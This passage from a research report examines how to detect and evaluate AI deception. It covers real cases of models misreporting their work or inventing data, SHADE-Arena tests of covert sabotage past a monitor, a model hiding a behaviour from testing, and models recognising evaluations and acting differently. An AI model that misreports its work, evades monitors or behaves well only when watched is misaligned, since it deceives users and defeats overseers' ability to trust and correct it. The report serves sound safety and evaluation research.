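| Case | What misled the user | Evidence of what the model knew | Evidence of intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
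| o1-preview's recipe | It hid that it couldn't provide the references | Its chain of thought | Weak |
| Claude's search | A summary that ignored the search results | Features for prompt injection | Features for concealment, but probably a trained habit |
| Earnings figures | Invented data attributed to a source | The failed attempts to get the data | Moderate, from the false attribution |
| Lakes | A citation to the model's own upload | The upload itself | Moderate, from not telling the user |
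| GPT-5.6 Sol's notes | Hidden errors and made-up data | The notes | Strong, from the notes |
| Censored Qwen models | False answers about politics | Correct answers at other times | Weak |

The laboratory tests most similar to the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports are the insider-trading test and those that compare an agent's final report with its log, as *AgentDecept* and *MCAIR* do. MASK and DolusChat are less similar because neither involves a long record of the model's own actions, so results on them may be a poor guide to how well a detector would catch such omissions.

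Researchers usually know more about a model's intent in laboratory tests because they give the model its aim. In SHADE-Arena, for example, they tell an agent to carry out a harmful task alongside its normal one without a monitor noticing. With the monitor set to flag about 1% of innocent runs, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded undetected only 7.7% of the time, and it usually revealed what it was doing in its reasoning. In real cases, a model may have no such instruction, and researchers must infer its aim from what it did.

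A model's beliefs can also change during training. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which models learned to pass coding tests by hard-coding the answers and, as they did, came to regard hard-coding as honest. An agent trained this way could mislead its user about the quality of its code while believing its own report. Its log would look the same as a lying agent's, but a detector that looked for a conflict between belief and statement might find nothing.

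These real cases mostly support the claim that models often misreport their work and that ordinary checks can catch them doing so. None of them shows a model keeping up a false story for a long time in pursuit of a secret goal.

### How many cases nobody has found

The known cases, like the labelled lies used to test detectors, are only those that some existing method could expose, so they can't show how common deception is. Combining the results of several methods doesn't solve this. Suppose a company checks the same runs in two ways. It finds 60 false reports by comparing reports with logs and 50 by reading the chain of thought. Both methods find 30 of the same reports, so the total is 80. The log check caught 30 of the 50 found by reading the chain of thought, or 60%. If the two methods work independently, the company can estimate that there are 60 / 0.6 = 100 false reports and that it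 has missed 20.

Now suppose there are another 100 false reports that no log contradicts and that leave no trace in the reasoning. The real total would be 200, but the company would get the same counts and make the same estimate, because the overlap between the methods gives no information about cases that neither can detect.

The censored models have a version of this problem too. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models answered sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely over ones that the models always refused. A model that hid something perfectly would never give the occasional truthful answer that shows it knew.

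Tests can also miss behaviour that is rare enough. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could exploit this by telling it to output a particular word at least once in real use but never during testing, which made up 10% of its runs. Each run has to decide without knowing what the others did. If there are N runs and each outputs the word with probability p, the chance of success is

(1 − p)^(0.1N) × [1 − (1 − p)^(0.9N)]

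The chance of success is the chance that the word never appears in testing multiplied by the chance that it appears at least once afterwards. With 1,000 runs, the best strategy is to produce the word with a probability of about 0.26% in each run, which succeeds about 70% of the time. When Claude couldn't reason first, it did badly unless the number of runs was trivially small. With private reasoning, it succeeded 63.3% of the time at 1,000 runs, not far below the maximum. Anthropic found the overall result reassuring because developers can currently read such reasoning, but said it could become a larger concern if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

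The public also depends on developers to disclose cases. Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case and request disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI admits that it used to disclose cases less often than it should have. A rise in published cases could therefore mean that models have become more deceptive, that detection has improved, or that companies are disclosing more.

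Developers acknowledge some of these limits. OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But in the system card's change log, OpenAI notes that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. The news site Transformer (2026) quotes the company as saying it would probably not catch Astra covertly underperforming on tests. It also quotes Apollo's view that low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence of good alignment.

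Some staff expect the problem to get worse. In November, an unnamed researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). This prediction is not evidence that any current model has done so.

A worst-case guarantee would help most with undetected lies, but nobody has one for any of these models. For now, the best way to check existing methods is to try a new one and see what it finds. After its main audit of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran 300 further investigations, each round building on the last. They found some new failures, but nothing that broadly contradicted the first results. Monitoring the model's features also found more omissions after prompt injections, but no new kind of deception. These results are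 mildly reassuring about lies these methods could have detected, but they reveal little about lies that leave no trace in a transcript and don't activate any feature researchers know to look for.

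## How accurate a detector must be and how to test it

### Rare lies and false alarms

Serious deception is probably rare in ordinary use, so even a detector that looks accurate in the laboratory can be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. Suppose a developer scans a million transcripts, and one in a thousand is deceptive. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 950 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive.

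If π is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

Raising t hardly helps here. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 lies, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting f to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, so about 90% of the flags are correct. The table gives the share of correct flags when t is 95%.

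| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% |

Laboratory tests often resemble the first row. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, tested their detectors on equal numbers of lies and truths. Nobody knows which row describes real use, and the row that applies differs between models. In *AgentDecept*, where each task puts an agent under some pressure to mislead, Zhang and colleagues judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's deceptive. At those rates, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be right in 97% of its flags on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% on GPT-6 Astra. As models become more honest, a larger share of flags will be false even if the detector stays the same.

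### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't depend on how common deception is, and it gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates no developer could tolerate. A hypothetical detector that catches nothing until its threshold is loose enough to flag 1% of honest transcripts, and then catches every lie, has an AUROC of 0.99. A second hypothetical detector catches 90% of lies with no false alarms but can't tell the other 10% from honest answers, so its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. On the million transcripts, the first detector raises 9,990 false alarms before it catches any lies, while the second catches 900 lies with no false alarms.

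Real detectors can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for explicit false claims on 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs by Gemini, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the deceptive runs. It caught 57% at a false positive rate of 2%, and all of them at 5%.

Those false positive rates are per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each turn of an honest run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest runs would have at least one. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, so the real share would be lower. Still, a developer can't estimate the workload without knowing whether the rate is per turn or per run.

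Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy exposes a badly placed threshold. EleutherAI reports that on the Iris dataset in Aletheia's Quest, the organisers' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen but a balanced accuracy of only 0.64. When Cooney and colleagues prompted Qwen to hide its belief about the user's gender, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. But neither measure accounts for how rare lies are. The detector that was wrong in 91% of its flags would have a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A more useful figure is the share of lies caught at a very low false positive rate, with a threshold chosen before the test.

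### What a test can establish without a proof

No test can show that a detector never fails, but a test can limit how often it fails on cases like those tested. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a detector's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases falls to 5% when np is about 3. So a researcher who sees no errors in n cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of lies takes 300 deceptive cases without a miss, and showing that it flags fewer than 0.01% of honest cases takes 30,000 without a false alarm. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

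The 300 deceptive cases are harder to get than the 30,000 honest ones. Developers already have huge numbers of ordinary transcripts, and to count false alarms they only need to read the ones the detector flags. A few unnoticed lies among the rest would barely change the result. But each deceptive case needs its own evidence that the model was lying.

The cases also have to be independent. *AgentDecept* has 477 task variants, made from only 257 original tasks. Its auditor reached a verdict on 472 runs by Claude Opus 5 and found no deception in any of them. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the model's rate of deception on such tasks would be about 0.6%. If variants of the same task tend to turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 3/257, or 1.2%. Both figures assume that the auditor missed no deception.

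Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this problem. If cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30,000 honest transcripts generated from 300 templates, 100 per template, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces them to about 2,750. The limit on the false positive rate then rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, enough to make about half of the flags false in the million-transcript example.

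The most important condition is that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose a detector misses 1% of familiar lies, but a fifth of the lies in real use are of a new kind that it can't detect. It will miss

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

of all lies, and testing it on another million familiar ones would not reveal this. False alarms can change as sharply, as they did when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK instead of DolusChat.

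One response is to count kinds of lie instead of individual lies. If the seven datasets in Liars' Bench were a random sample of the kinds of lie that will occur, then at the same confidence level, a detector that worked on all seven could still fail on up to 35% of kinds. (For small samples the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is a little below 3/n.) Nobody can draw a random sample of future lies, so even this weak conclusion depends on a judgement about what future models will do. A proof would avoid the sampling problem, but only for the kinds of lie its definition covered.

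### How accurate is accurate enough

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what people do with its results. If a flag only prompts a closer look, a fairly poor detector can be worth using. In the million-transcript example, a reviewer who reads the flagged transcripts finds a lie in about one of every 12, compared with one in 1,000 transcripts read at random. At ten minutes each, the 10,940 flagged transcripts would take about 1,800 hours to read. An automated second check that kept 90% of the lies and cleared 95% of the false alarms would leave 855 lies and about 500 false alarms to read. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

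An audit before release has to reach a conclusion about a model, not a transcript. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 5% of honest models and misses 20% of models with a hidden goal. If the auditor initially sees a 10% chance of a hidden goal, a clean result lowers it to 2%. If the auditor starts at 50%, a clean result lowers it only to 17%. The strong hope described by Cooney and colleagues requires going from 50% to 5%, so the audit would have to miss no more than about 5% of models with a hidden goal.

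A test could show that only if the detector caught every one of about 60 independently built models with hidden goals. Cooney's team built 13. A detector that caught all 13 could still miss up to 21% of such models, and models trained by one team in one way are hardly independent. So the strong hope is out of reach for now partly because there are too few models to test on, however good the detectors are.

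A detector needs to be most accurate when it is the only reason to trust a model, and how accurate depends on how the harm would happen. If a plan requires five lies and catching one is enough to stop it, a detector that catches half of all lies will miss the whole plan about 3% of the time. If a single lie could do irreversible damage, a detector that catches 99% of lies has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 attempts. Both calculations assume that the detector's chance of catching one lie doesn't depend on whether it caught the others. If a model's lies all share a feature that the detector can't read, every one of them might get through.

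FAR.AI's team is more hopeful about lie detection than most, but writes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that it still seems risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard. The team also asks AI companies to say which properties would matter most for using detectors in training, such as speed, accuracy or the false positive rate. Outside researchers are therefore designing detectors without knowing what requirements to meet. A worst-case guarantee would add the most in this third use, because no feasible number of tests can cover lies that nobody has thought of.

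### What a convincing test includes

In February 2026, FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers in San Francisco to discuss how to test deception detectors. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed on five requirements for any serious work on detection. Researchers should explain how they know a model is lying, state the assumptions their method depends on, test it outside its training data, define exactly what it detects, and describe the inputs they tested it on.

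Participants disagreed more about whether researchers should also have to state their intended balance between missed lies and false alarms. Seven voted to require it, five thought it desirable but not essential, and two thought it neither. One suggested requiring it for detectors in use but not for research papers. Requiring it for detectors in use seems like the minimum, given how much the base rate matters.

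A test must first define deception. Aletheia's Quest covered only lies, and its definition didn't require any intent to mislead. EleutherAI's team points out that this definition includes a reply in which a model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. A detector could get credit for spotting the announcement. The definition also excludes reports that mislead only by omission, which released models often produce.

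Once researchers have verified what the model believes, they need to hold out whole kinds of lie from training, not just examples of each. Otherwise the test can miss the kind of failure that Hopkins and colleagues found in their fine-tuned detectors. One group at the workshop proposed that researchers who train a detector should study at least two sources of data. Two is a low minimum, since a probe can work on one new dataset and invert its predictions on the next.

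#### Honest cases that look like lies

Honest examples should be as similar to the deceptive ones as possible. In a good pair from *AgentDecept*, two agents had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return-label email to the user's friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. The other created a text file with the original file's name, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. A detector that separates these two runs can't be relying on the topic, the tools or the unreadable label, because both runs share them. The dishonest run also scored higher for task completion, so a test of task success alone would have favoured it.

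The benchmark also pairs each task with a version that has no pressure. These controls aren't enough to test a detector, which could learn to recognise pressure rather than lies. Testing for that requires runs in which an agent stayed honest under pressure.

Another useful control is to test a detector on only honest text. Lin and colleagues found that their sandbagging detectors could separate one model's honest text from another's with high accuracy, which showed that the detectors were recognising the writer. The same study found that a monitor model tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, so it would also have tended to suspect honest mistakes.

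#### Simple baselines

A complicated detector should have to beat simple ones, such as a rule that flags every "I don't know" or a language model that reads only the text. In Aletheia's Quest, entries could win a prize only if they beat the organisers' baselines. The language model that read only the text did so well on the Iris dataset that EleutherAI's team calls the dataset trivial.

The strength of a text-only baseline depends on which model reads the text. In the first week of the contest, a text-only entry reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, beating every entry that week with access to the suspect model's internals. The organisers later disqualified it for using a more capable judge than the rules allowed. A claim that a probe outperforms reading the text therefore means little unless the researchers say which model read it.

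#### Keeping the test separate

If developers have trained a model against a detector, that detector's verdict is no longer independent evidence about the model. Nevertheless, nine of 16 voters at the workshop wanted to drop the requirement that every new method be shown to still work after being used in training, mostly because they saw this as a large research question of its own. One suggestion was that researchers say whether they claim their detector is safe to train against. That seems reasonable for a research paper, but a developer who uses the detector in training needs to test whether it still works afterwards.

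The detector's designers can also overfit to the test. EleutherAI's two researchers produced about 290 versions of their detector in a month, with much help from coding agents. If 290 equally good detectors were each scored with a random error of about 0.016, which is typical for a dataset of 400 examples, the best would score about 0.05 too high. The real effect would be smaller, because the scores of similar detectors tend to be wrong in the same direction. Near the end of the contest, the team found that entries whose leaderboard scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on unfamiliar kinds of deception. It built its own collection of 28 datasets to check for this.

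#### Independent teams

The strongest protection is to have people who didn't build the detector create the test cases and keep them secret. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) explains that nine independent teams made datasets for a deception-detection contest, and that the organisers would run each submitted detector themselves on data its builders hadn't seen. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for those teams, required applicants to say which lies they would target, how they would verify the labels, and why existing detectors would struggle. Teams could receive up to $25,000 plus computing costs, and had to keep their datasets private until the contest ended.

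The contest ranked detectors by their average AUROC across the hidden datasets. This favors detectors that work on many datasets, but an average can hide a complete failure on one. A detector that scored 0.95 on nine datasets and 0.13 on a tenth would average 0.87. For an audit, the lowest score and the share of lies caught at a strict threshold matter more than the average.

In the proposal that the workshop's participants rated highest, one team would train a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without setting off the other team's monitor, and the other team could question the model. Such a test uses lies chosen to defeat the detector, so it comes closer to the worst case than a random sample of lies does. If the monitor passed, that would show only that this particular team failed to defeat it with the time and tools it had. The workshop's discussion group on monitoring therefore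 wanted researchers to report what a monitor is robust to, not just whether it passed.

The other favoured proposals were asking a suspect follow-up questions and applying the detector to its answers, playing games that reward deception, and staging debates to see whether a detector helps a judge decide correctly. Participants gave low ratings to transcripts of models told to lie and to collections of sycophantic answers, which they considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception. Many published results rely on these kinds of data. But the ratings are a small group's opinions, and nobody has shown that detectors that do well on the favoured tests also do well in real use.

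### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed test is misleading if models recognise it and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training had cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Both organisations warned that some of the improvement might have come from models getting better at noticing that they were being tested. Their experiments supported this concern, since covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being tested (*The Evaluation Differential*, 2026).

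Later models can often tell tests from real use when someone asks them to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors, and developers have since released more capable models.

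The researchers also found a familiar flaw in this sort of measurement. Every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude as more typical of real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in the answers, and the researchers had to correct for it.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for both in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated MASK prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But at most 6% of each model's answers to MASK prompts showed any sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which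 ones.

This suggests that counting the times a model mentions being tested will underestimate how often it notices. The evidence is limited because MASK prompts differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests. If a lie-detection dataset takes its lies from MASK and its honest answers from ordinary conversations, a probe that only recognises tests could score above 0.7 without detecting any lies. Developers can avoid this by including honest answers from the same artificial scenarios.

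Testers may still catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, provided it fails to detect some tests. If it misclassifies 20% of tests as real use, and its errors are independent, it has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of getting through 20 tests without misbehaving. Its chance would be much higher if it misbehaved only when it had strong evidence of real use, or if all the tests shared a feature that identified them as tests. In either case, running more tests of the same kind would add little.

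Some evaluators already withhold a verdict when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measures this recognition by checking whether models mention a test unprompted and by asking them to distinguish its scenarios from records of real use.

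More realistic scenarios should help, but only up to a point. The institute notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are. Running the detector on real traffic avoids this problem but brings back the difficulties of rare lies and missing labels, since reviewers can check the transcripts it flags but can't read all the ones it passes.
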